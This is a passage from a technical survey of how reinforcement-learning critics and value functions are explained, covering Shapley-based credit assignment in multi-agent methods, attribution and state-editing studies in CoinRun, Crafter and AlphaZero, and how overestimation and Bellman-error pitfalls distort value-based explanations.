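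To calculate v(1), we have to say what agent 2 does when it isn't on the team. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining group behavior, has absent agents follow a baseline policy. For a team that always chooses action 1 in the matrix game, the choice of baseline makes a large difference:

| What an absent agent does | v(nobody) | v(one agent) | v(both) | Credit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
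| Chooses action 2 | 0 | −12 | 8 | 4 |
| Chooses at random | −4.44 | −5.33 | 8 | 6.22 |
| Chooses action 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

All three credits are correct answers to different questions. Each is a comparison with a baseline, so an explanation that reports a credit without its baseline is incomplete.

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) combines the Shapley value with Q-learning. Its theory gives every group of agents a reward that depends only on that group's actions, so an absent agent has no effect. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and that two groups can always do at least as well together as apart. The matrix game violates the assumption about negative rewards, as does the hunting game in the paper's own experiments, which penalizes an agent for trying to catch prey alone.

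In practice SHAQ never observes a smaller group. It learns from the full team's reward by reducing the error

r + γ Σ maxQᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ) − Σ δᵢQᵢ(s, aᵢ),

where δᵢ is 1 if agent i took its greedy action and a learned weight otherwise. With every δᵢ set to 1 this is VDN, so SHAQ differs only in how it treats actions that an agent considers inferior.

When everyone acts optimally, the theory gives all agents equal credit. This conflicts with a basic property of the Shapley value, that an agent who adds nothing gets nothing. If agent 1 can earn 10 alone and agent 2 adds nothing, their Shapley values are 10 and 0, but the theory gives them 5 each. The derivation includes an offset that is meant to allow for such agents, but it also requires the offsets to be non-negative and their sum, with positive weights, to be zero, which forces every offset to be zero.

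The evidence for SHAQ's credits comes from selected scenes. Two hunters catching prey together received credits of 4.29 and 4.06, two standing next to prey without catching it received 3.29 and 3.12, and two far away received 2.47 and 2.84. In a StarCraft battle, a soldier facing away from the enemy received 0.84, less than its fighting teammates. These numbers fit what a viewer would expect, but testing the soldier's contribution would mean removing it and measuring how much worse the team did.

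Two papers object to the approach itself. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that methods like SHAQ treat all agents as one large group, which is a poor fit for tasks that need several smaller ones. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that learning a value for each of many groups makes training unstable. Its method instead trains credits to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value.

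### Making the mixture readable

Another option is to keep the per-agent terms and make the mixing step easier to read. In NA²Q, from Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA2Q*, the team value is

Qₜₒₜ = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢfᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼfᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ).

Each function f takes one agent's term or two agents' terms as input, so people can plot it as a curve or a heat map. The weights α depend on the state and the agents' observations. In one food-gathering scene, two agents had individual weights of 0.02 and 0.03 but a weight of 0.10 as a pair. Liu, Zhu and Chen read this as a sign that the agents had learned to cooperate.

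They also checked whether the explanations are stable across training runs. A pair function can absorb part of what either agent does alone, so different runs could split the same total differently. Over ten runs on one StarCraft map, the single-agent curves had a standard deviation of 0.124, on a scale where contributions ran from roughly −2 to 2. But a stable split can still be wrong about who contributed what. NA²Q also keeps its functions monotonic, so it can't reproduce the matrix game even with a pair function.

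The curves show exactly how the network computes Qₜₒₜ, as Liu, Zhu and Chen claim. But each agent chooses its actions using its own Qᵢ, so changing a pair function after training would change the predicted team value without changing any agent's actions.

*High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) extends the earlier models to interactions among larger groups. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the team value and credits through named cooperation concepts, which people can change after training to find out which ones are wrong. Changing the concepts comes closer to testing faithfulness than choosing scenes does, although it tests only how credit is calculated.

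*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies, in particular how certain they become about what to do and how closely their preferences agree. The method doesn't use a critic, so it works when no reliable value function is available. It describes the agents' influence on each other's behavior but doesn't measure whether that influence earned the team any reward.

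## Finding what in the observation moves the critic

Splitting a value by reward type, time or team member doesn't show which parts of the observation affected the critic's estimate. If the value of a game screen suddenly drops, a designer may want to know whether an enemy or a patch of background caused the drop.

Researchers mostly use two procedures to find which parts of an observation affect the critic's output. In attribution, they divide the difference between the current value and some baseline among the parts of the input. In editing, they change one thing in the state, run the critic again and compare the two values.

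The two can give different answers. Suppose a critic assigns a value of 0.5 to an empty room and 0.9 to a room with a key and a door. It might raise the value only when both objects are present, or either one might be enough.

| What raises the value to 0.9 | Drop if we remove the key | Drop if we remove the door | Shapley value of each object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
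| Either one | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.4 in both cases but don't distinguish the two critics. Single edits do, but anyone who tested the critic in the bottom row with only single edits would conclude that it ignores both objects.

### Objects in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end. Researchers trained a PPO agent on it for about two billion steps, using one network for both the policy and the value. The coin is the only reward and the discount is slight, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

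The researchers attributed this value to the activations of the third of five hidden layers that process the image. They chose that layer because its features were the easiest to interpret. They used integrated gradients, as Lin and colleagues did for named predictions, but here the straight line runs from all-zero activations to the layer's actual activations.

The layer has 32 channels at every position in the image, too many to read, so the researchers used a standard technique for finding a few recurring patterns in a large table of numbers. Some of the patterns responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Coloring the screen according to these patterns let the researchers see which objects raised or lowered the value.

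They then looked for moments when the advantage estimates were unusually high or low, and found two clear mistakes. In one, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behavior, so the attributions explain two wrong predictions but no actions.

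Attributions can also have the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw pattern raised the value at one position and lowered it right next to it. The researchers' best guess is that this comes from things that tend to appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should add 2 percentage points to the value, a network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two networks would make the same predictions on ordinary levels, and only a level with a coin and no wall, or the reverse, would tell them apart. (Later experiments that moved the coin tested agents in a similar way.)

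How readable the attributions are also depends on how many levels the agent was trained on. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. Two of the researchers judged whether features made sense, and on average they accepted 20% of the features of agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The researchers treat these figures as illustrative because the judgments were subjective and the judges could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen.

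### Blinding the network to buzzsaws

To check their reading of the features, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a − v (v · a)/‖v‖²

in place of the activations a. This subtracts the part of a that points along v and leaves the rest alone. They did not retrain the network. In a separate edit, they removed the feature for enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by what the agent hit.

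| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mostly caused the expected failures. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around. But the buzzsaw edit only partly worked. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, far more than the edited network did. So the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attributions missed.

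This edit is much stronger evidence than the colored screens because it changes what the agent does. It can do so because the policy and the value share every layer except the last. The researchers found the buzzsaw feature by looking for what lowers the value, but removing it from a shared layer also hides it from the policy. If the actor and critic had been separate networks, the same edit to the critic would not have caused any extra collisions.

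The experiment therefore supports the explanation that the agent jumped because it detected a buzzsaw, but not that it jumped because the buzzsaw lowered its estimate of success. PPO's policy doesn't use the value to choose actions, so if we changed only the value output, the agent would jump as before.

A feature found through the value function may not matter to the policy, which can ignore it even when it is in a layer they share. The edit was needed to show that this policy used the buzzsaw feature.

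### Shapley values of a critic

Other researchers attribute the value directly to the features of the observation, treating them as members of a team who share credit for the critic's output. Each feature's share, called its Shapley value, is the average change in that output when we reveal the feature. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) examined what these shares mean.

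The calculation needs a value for an observation with some features hidden. To get it, Beechey and colleagues average the critic's value over all states that match the visible features, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it.

One of their examples is a two-by-two grid with the goal to the north. Each move costs 1 and reaching the goal adds 10. The best action is always North, which is worth 8 from the southern row and 9 from the northern row. The agent is in the southwest square, and its observation is its x and y coordinates.

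| Visible features | Average Q for North | Return if the agent sees only these |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 8 | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is visible, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 and x has a value of 0. Yet the agent would go north and get a return of 8 whatever it saw, so the y-coordinate affects neither its behavior nor its performance.

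The tic-tac-toe example has the opposite problem, since every square gets a share of 0 even though the opponent's marks force the agent to block.

Both results occur because hiding a feature in this calculation removes information from the critic's input, but the critic still predicts the returns of an agent that sees the full observation. Beechey and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such explanations have no meaningful connection to behavior or performance, and that researchers who had earlier applied Shapley values to critics had overlooked this.

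They proposed a different calculation for performance. In the state of interest, it hides features from the agent, lets the agent act on what remains and measures the return. In the four-square grid, this correctly gives 0 for both coordinates. In a taxi game, it showed that seeing the destination before picking up the passenger reduced performance. An agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

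### Explaining a prediction as a prediction

In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues still apply the calculation to critics, but they now say that the shares of a critic's output properly explain its prediction, whether or not the prediction is accurate. On this view, the zeros in tic-tac-toe are correct because no square helps to predict a result that never varies.

A small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how much the explanations can differ. The hidden code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. It guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has a large positive share in the explanations of the agent's next guess and its return, because it rules out two codes. But it has a large negative share in the explanation of the predicted value, because the agent would have been better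 off learning that no letter was in the right place, which would have meant the code was BB. Someone who took the critic's shares as reasons for the next guess would think that the clue counted against that guess.

The same happened in a four-by-four game of Minesweeper with two mines. The number in one square was the only clue that located the second mine, and it had the largest share in the explanations of behavior and return. In the explanation of the predicted value, opened squares generally had positive shares and unopened squares had negative ones. These shares reflect how much of the board is open more than which clue the agent needed.

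The mismatch arises partly because we are explaining a single value. An agent that chooses by Q compares actions, so we can instead attribute the difference between two Q-values. In the four-square grid, going north is better than stepping sideways by exactly 1 in every square, so both coordinates get a share of 0 and the misleading −0.5 disappears. In tic-tac-toe, the advantage of blocking over another move depends on the opponent's marks, so those marks would no longer all get 0. This method works only with a critic that estimates Q, and it explains behavior only if the agent chooses by comparing Q-values.

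### Hidden features and unused features

Even when they are used only to explain predictions, Shapley values can give credit to features that the critic never uses. For example, the car that follows road signs gets a return of 8 from the first sign (right, 10 miles) and 9 from the second (left, 2 miles). Suppose its critic uses only the arrow. The table shows each feature's share of the credit at the first sign for two ways of filling in a hidden feature.

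| How we fill in a hidden feature | Share of the arrow | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| From states that match the visible feature | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| From all states, ignoring the visible feature | −0.5 | 0 |

With the matching method, a distance of 10 miles implies that the arrow points right, so the distance gets half the credit. The other method correctly shows that the critic doesn't use the distance. But it also gives the critic impossible signs, such as a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles. A neural network's output for such signs may be meaningless, because none appeared in training.

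Beechey and colleagues mainly use the matching method, partly to avoid impossible states. It shows which information in the observation is relevant to the prediction. The other method shows more directly what the critic itself uses, as long as the mixed states remain plausible.

Computing exact Shapley values also takes far too long for most agents. An observation with 36 features has about 69 billion possible subsets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate the shares:

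1. One network learns to predict the critic's output while a random set of features is hidden. Many states look the same to it, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the number the Shapley formula needs.
2. Another network takes a state and outputs a share for every feature at once. It learns to make the shares of any set of features add up to the change in value from revealing that set.
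3. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally over the features, so that the total is exactly right.

The same approach works for behavior and returns. In a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error for explanations of the return fell below 0.01. Training explanations of behavior took about as many updates with 36 features and at least 280 billion states as with 24 features. However, nobody can compute the exact shares for games of that size, so a low training error shows only that the second network matches the first, which could itself be wrong.

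Beechey and Şimşek also trained networks to explain predictions while the agent was still learning. When the agent's policy changed quickly, the explanations became much less accurate unless the explanation networks got ten or more updates per policy update. These shares therefore come from a learned approximation of the critic, which itself approximates the true value.

### Editing one thing in Crafter

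Editing a state avoids the need to choose how to hide a feature, as long as the edited state could really occur. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses this approach with a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses.

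The agent's observation is a list of symbols, so the researchers could change one entry and leave the rest intact. For each test, they wrote down which version of a state should have the highest value if the critic had learned a rule of the game. They then counted how often the critic gave that version the highest value, using states from 10,000 episodes.

| Test | Expected result | Number of cases | Critic agreed |
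|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond and iron pickaxe together have the highest value of the four combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron | Iron and stone pickaxe together have the highest value of the four combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant | A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water | Visible water adds the most value when health and water levels are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
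| Food | A visible cow adds the most value when health and food levels are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |
| Inventory | Items from late in the game lower the value of both early and late states | 10,000 | 89.06% |

A critic that ranked states at random would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time, so the trained critic had clearly learned something. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it had learned the rules for collecting these items, such as needing an iron pickaxe to collect diamonds.

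The diamond test alone doesn't show that the critic has learned that an iron pickaxe is needed to mine a diamond. A critic that added 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe would pass every time without having learned this. A better test is whether a visible diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. Naderi and colleagues provide a partial answer by reporting that extra items in the inventory usually lower the value. If an iron pickaxe also lowers the value when there is no diamond, simple addition can't explain the result.

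The water and food tests are better designed because they compare how much a resource adds to the critic's value estimate in different conditions. A critic that gave a fixed bonus for visible water would fail these tests. The agreement is lower, but it is more convincing evidence that the critic combines the agent's needs with its surroundings.

Another reason for caution about the diamond, iron and plant tests is that all their states come from just before the agent collected the item. The version that should have the highest value is therefore always the real state, and the others are edited. A critic that gave low values to unfamiliar states would also do well on these tests. Naderi and colleagues note that their diamond test covers only diamonds the agent can collect immediately.

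The inventory result shows that a critic can rely on a shortcut. The agent has no memory, so it can't record which achievements it has completed. But its inventory is a good indicator, because an agent with many tools has already collected most of the available rewards. When the researchers gave early states the inventory from a later point in the episode, the critic's value estimate usually fell.

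The critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, even though an agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The agent made a wood pickaxe in every evaluation episode at this stage of training, so the lower value does not indicate a dislike of tools. The reward for making the pickaxe comes in the step when the agent makes it, so V(s′), the value of the next state, does not include it. Comparing V(s′) alone is therefore misleading, as it is with reward shaping.

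### From negative values to motives

The agent entered lava and died in 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes. Naderi and colleagues link these deaths to the critic. It gave negative values to 71.84% of the states immediately before the agent entered the lava, and in 99.2% the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, on a scale that goes up to 9. They call states with negative values "depressed" and suggest that the agent recognized that its health was about to decline and chose to end the episode.

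The rewards do make this possible. Once the agent has completed every achievement and has full health, its only future rewards come from recovering health it must first lose. With γ = 0.99, losing a point now and recovering it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Entering lava ends the episode with no penalty, so it is worth 0, slightly better than −0.01.

However, the negative values can't have made the agent step into the lava, because a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions.

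An agent that was certain to enter the lava would have a return of 0, so an accurate critic would predict 0 rather than a negative value. A negative value before the agent enters the lava means either that the policy might well have done something else, with worse results, or that the critic was wrong. The 71.84% also needs to be compared with how often the value is negative in states that don't lead to lava. Negative values may be common there too, because the value stays close to zero for most of the later part of an episode.

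The critic could have influenced this behavior during training. When the agent steps into lava, there is no reward and no next state, so the estimated advantage is 0 − V(s). If V(s) is −0.2, the advantage is 0.2 and that update makes the step more likely. But by the baseline argument, the critic's value for the current state does not affect the average update. The average update depends on whether lava leads to a higher return than the alternatives, which depends mainly on the rewards.

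To fix this, Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. It no longer ended its episodes in this way, and it became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. This is good evidence that the original rewards caused the behavior, although the researchers trained each agent with only one random seed. The result is not evidence about the critic's role, because the new rewards produced both a new policy and a new critic.

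The remedy also doesn't show whether the agent was avoiding future penalties or was just careless. An agent with almost nothing left to gain has little reason to learn to avoid lava, so a penalty for dying would correct carelessness too. The researchers could test this more directly by applying their own method to the policy. They could refill the agent's food, water and energy just before it enters the lava and check whether the probability of that step falls. If it does, the agent's behavior depends on its needs, as their explanation requires. If it doesn't, carelessness becomes more likely.

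### Human concepts in AlphaZero's evaluations

A single square or inventory item is often too small a unit for a useful explanation. Chess players, for example, talk about material (which pieces each side has), mobility and the safety of the king. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tests how well such concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

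They took the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers had written a formula for each one. They then fitted

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

to AlphaZero's value for 100,000 positions from human games. Here each c is the score for one concept, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Repeating this for versions of the network saved during training showed how the weights changed.

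When the researchers used only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights gradually approached the piece values taught to beginners, in which a queen is worth far more than a pawn. This took about 128,000 of the million training steps. With the broader concepts, material mattered early, but the weights for king safety, threats and mobility increased substantially only from about 32,000 steps.

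Games between the saved versions suggest that these changes affected how AlphaZero played. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reviewed the games before seeing the other results. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, while the one from 32,000 steps evaluated it well and won all 100 games between them. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account agrees with the order in which the weights grew, but the policy was improving over the same period, so the games don't isolate the effect of the value function.

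The fitted formula is a surrogate for the critic and, as is usual with surrogates, a large weight on a concept doesn't prove that AlphaZero computes it. The concept may only tend to accompany something else that AlphaZero computes. McGrath and colleagues say that their method reveals correlation, not causation.

Chess positions are hard to edit one concept at a time. In Crafter, researchers can remove a diamond and leave everything else alone, but in chess they can't change king safety without moving pieces, which also changes mobility and threats. The longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* considers editing the network's activations instead, as in CoinRun. This would test whether the network uses the activations that researchers believe represent the concept. But the edit could put the network into a state it never reaches in normal play, and its output might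 then be incoherent.

If someone showed that a concept changes AlphaZero's value, that would explain more of its behavior than the same finding would for PPO, because AlphaZero uses its value network while searching for a move. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, so they did not trace a concept through to a chosen move.

A list of human concepts also can't reveal a concept that people haven't thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network without starting from human definitions, and asked four leading grandmasters to learn them from example positions. It reports that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A formula built from Stockfish's concepts could show the lower weight on material, but it has no term for switching between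 sides of the board.

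## Errors in learned critics and how they distort explanations

When the CoinRun critic mistook a background shape for a coin, anyone could see the error on the screen. Most critic errors are harder to notice because nobody sees the true value next to the estimate. These errors are also partly systematic, because the way critics learn tends to inflate the values of chosen actions and to leave the values of rejected actions poorly tested.

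A wrong value estimate can still be the real cause of an action, as it was for the HRA agent that kept hitting the wall. This is true only if the agent chooses actions by their estimated values, because a separate policy may not share the critic's error.

### Why the chosen action looks too good

Suppose an agent has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate for each has its own random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is too high on average, but the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of the ten averages 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the averages for two actions (0.56) and three (0.85). Explaining the choice by saying the action has a higher value than the others would be wrong, because the estimates differ only by noise.

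The bias can also arise when the actions have different true values. Let a be the action with the highest estimate and b the action with the highest true value. The estimate for a is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of a is at most that of b, so the error for a (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the error for b. The error for b averages 0, so the error for a averages 0 or more.

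In Q-learning, the overestimate also enters training, because the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) contains a maximum. Updates then carry the excess back to earlier states. If every state had ten equally good actions and the noise never shrank, the excess would settle at 1.54γ/(1 − γ), or about 152 at γ = 0.99. In practice the excess is usually smaller, because the noise shrinks as a critic learns.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's estimates with the returns its policies earned. The estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose enormously during training, and the scores fell when the rise began. In Pong, the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate. A critic that overrates every action equally still ranks them correctly,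 so the harm comes from overestimates that differ between actions.

Double Q-learning, an older method that van Hasselt and colleagues adapted to DQN, trains two critics and uses one to pick the next action and the other to evaluate it:

r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′.

If the errors of the two critics are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overrate a* than any other action. The adapted version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second critic. DQN already keeps this copy to stabilize its targets, so no extra network has to be trained. With no other change, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. This is good evidence that overestimation had been making the policies worse.

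Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of the network, which still shares many of the current network's errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) therefore trained two Q-functions on different samples of experience, using each one's evaluations in the other's training targets. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and beat it on 47 of 57 games.

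These methods correct the training targets, but a reader can reintroduce part of the bias. Explanations usually quote the value of the chosen action, and that value will tend to be too high if the same estimates were used to select the action. With two critics, the reader could use one to select the action and quote the other's estimate of its value.

### Twin critics and the opposite error

DDPG trains its actor to output the action with the highest Q, which moves the actor toward whatever the critic rates highly, including actions it overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this causes overestimation under fairly mild assumptions, even though DDPG never computes a maximum over a list of actions. On two simulated walking robots, they also found that the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was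 clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes.

The Double DQN trick did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic methods, because the policy changes so slowly that the older network is almost the same as the current one. "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. SAC does the same.

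Taking the lower of two critics' estimates causes the opposite error, underestimation. If an action is worth 0 and both critics have unit noise, the lower estimate averages −0.56. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (2023) reports that this underestimation usually appears early in learning, or when rewards or observations are corrupted.

The lower estimate also falls further where the critics' estimates are less certain. Suppose two states are both worth 10, and the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first state and 5 in the second. The lower estimate averages 9.4 in the first and 7.2 in the second. An agent trained on these targets learns to prefer the first state because its estimates are more certain, even though both states are worth the same. Fujimoto and colleagues regard this preference as a benefit because it makes policy updates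 safer. But someone reading the values as forecasts can't tell from the number alone how much of it reflects expected reward and how much reflects caution.

### The rejected action has the least data

Underestimates tend to last longer than overestimates. When an agent tries an overrated action, it gets a lower return than predicted, and the estimate comes down. But the agent avoids underrated actions, so it collects little experience that could raise their estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates because policy updates don't propagate them.

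A learned critic has the least data on actions that the agent seldom takes, which is a problem for any explanation that compares two actions. For example, explaining why an agent did not cross a bridge requires the critic's estimate of the value of crossing it, and that estimate may be inaccurate if the agent has seldom crossed.

Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 10. An agent has taken the tunnel 10,000 times, with an average return of 50, and the bridge 25 times, with an average of 47. The standard error, a measure of how far an average is likely to be from the true value, is 0.1 for the tunnel and 2 for the bridge. The tunnel's measured advantage is 3, but its true advantage could plausibly be anything from −1 to 7, and almost all of this uncertainty comes from the bridge's average.

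A neural network can fill gaps by generalizing from similar cases, but not always accurately. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the values of ten actions, using exact values from only some states. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart. A more flexible curve matched every sample exactly but was less accurate between them, even though the data contained no noise.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, measured how a critic's error depends on its training data in simulated robot tasks. They trained critics to evaluate one fixed expert policy, using data from that policy or from noisier versions of it. With noisier data, a critic has to estimate values for many actions that the expert would not take. On a running task called HalfCheetah, the average error of one standard type of critic was 3% of the average true value with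 the expert's own data, and 25% when half the actions were random and the rest had strong noise added.

### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

A critic's training loss seems like an obvious place to look for such errors. For critics that bootstrap, the loss is based on the Bellman error,

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

which is the gap between an estimate and the target built from the next estimate. A reader needs to know the value error, Δ(s, a), which is the gap between the estimate and the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues derive the relation between the two:

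ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

If neighboring estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors largely cancel when the Bellman error is computed. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a critic that overrates everything by 100 has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. A critic that is off by 1 in a random direction for each action also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, even though its value error is a hundred times smaller.

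Suppose two critics have the same Bellman error. The first adds 100 to the true value of every action, while the second predicts reward well but may put two close actions in the wrong order. The first explains the agent's choices better because its differences between actions are exactly right. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know how much reward to expect. Since the Bellman error is the same for both, it doesn't show which critic is better for explaining choices or for predicting reward.

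Missing data makes things worse because a critic can be wrong even when its training loss is zero. In the small world with states 1, 2 and 3, suppose the agent's experience includes every step from states 2 and 3 but none from state 1, and the critic happens to assign V(1) = 1.1. Going up from state 2 then has a value of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, compared with 0.9 for going down. Every recorded step satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so the training loss is zero. A greedy agent goes up, away from the reward, although going up is actually worth at most 0.729. The explanation "up leads to a valuable state" relies on an estimate that no experience supports. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data lacks a step that the policy might reach, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero Bellman error on the data.

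Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They compared critics that minimize the Bellman error directly with critics trained toward a frozen copy of themselves, the usual practice in methods like DQN. The results below are for a simulated humanoid, with the value error as a percentage of the average true value.

| Training method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
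| Direct minimization | Expert's own | 1.11 | 6% |
| Direct minimization | Very noisy | 0.07 | 63% |
| Frozen targets | Expert's own | 45.58 | 2% |
| Frozen targets | Very noisy | 483.69 | 10% |

The critic with the lowest Bellman error was by far the least accurate. But when Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one training method at a time and used the policy's own data, Bellman error correlated strongly with the error in the critic's values. A developer can therefore use Bellman error to track a single critic's progress, but a low Bellman error doesn't show that the critic's values are accurate.

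Errors also accumulate over time. As the 2018 paper on TD3 shows, a bootstrapped value equals the expected sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of the errors left over at each later step. If that error is 0.1 in the same direction at every step, the total is 10 at γ = 0.99, so part of what looks like distant reward may be the sum of many small errors.

### How easily the order changes

Most explanations of a choice depend on which action has the higher value. If each estimate can be off by as much as e, the higher estimate is certain to belong to the better action only if the estimates differ by more than 2e. For example, if two actions are worth 100 and 99, a critic accurate to within 1% might estimate the first at 99 and the second at 99.9, which puts them in the wrong order.

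The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. It is often small because a good policy can recover from one bad step. In state 2 of the small world, the two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.729 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.99 and 0.970, so an error of 2% in each value is enough to change their order.

Ben-Haim's notes show how the chance of a correct choice depends on the gap between the actions' true values. In the example, three actions have evenly spaced true values, and each estimate has unit noise.

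| Spacing between true values | Chance of picking the best action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 98% |

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much an agent can lose by acting on such estimates. Let Q* be the action values under the best policy, and suppose every estimate is within e of Q*. The agent picks b over the best action a only if the estimate for b is at least as high, so

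Q*(s, b) + e ≥ Q*(s, a) − e.

One wrong choice therefore costs at most 2e. The agent may make such a choice at every step, so the total loss is at most

2e + γ2e + γ²2e + … = 2e/(1 − γ).

For a critic that estimates state values, with the rewards and transitions known, the limit is 2γe/(1 − γ).

This guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100. An error of 1, which is 1% of that range, gives a limit of 200, which is larger than any possible loss. An error of 0.01 gives a limit of 2. We also can't calculate e without knowing the true values. Singh and Yee note that e is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, but calculating this bound requires the Bellman error in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

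A critic can have a small loss and still fail to distinguish success from failure. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and γ = 0.9. The best policy is worth about 0.00003 at the start, and a policy that never reaches the goal is worth 0. A critic with an error of 0.0001 would be extremely accurate by most standards, but its estimates could not distinguish these two policies.

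The limit applies to lost reward, but an explanation can be wrong even where little reward is at stake. An agent choosing between two actions of nearly equal value loses almost nothing by picking the worse one. But an explanation of why the chosen action was better would then describe a difference that doesn't exist or that favors the other action.

### Errors that cancel between reward types

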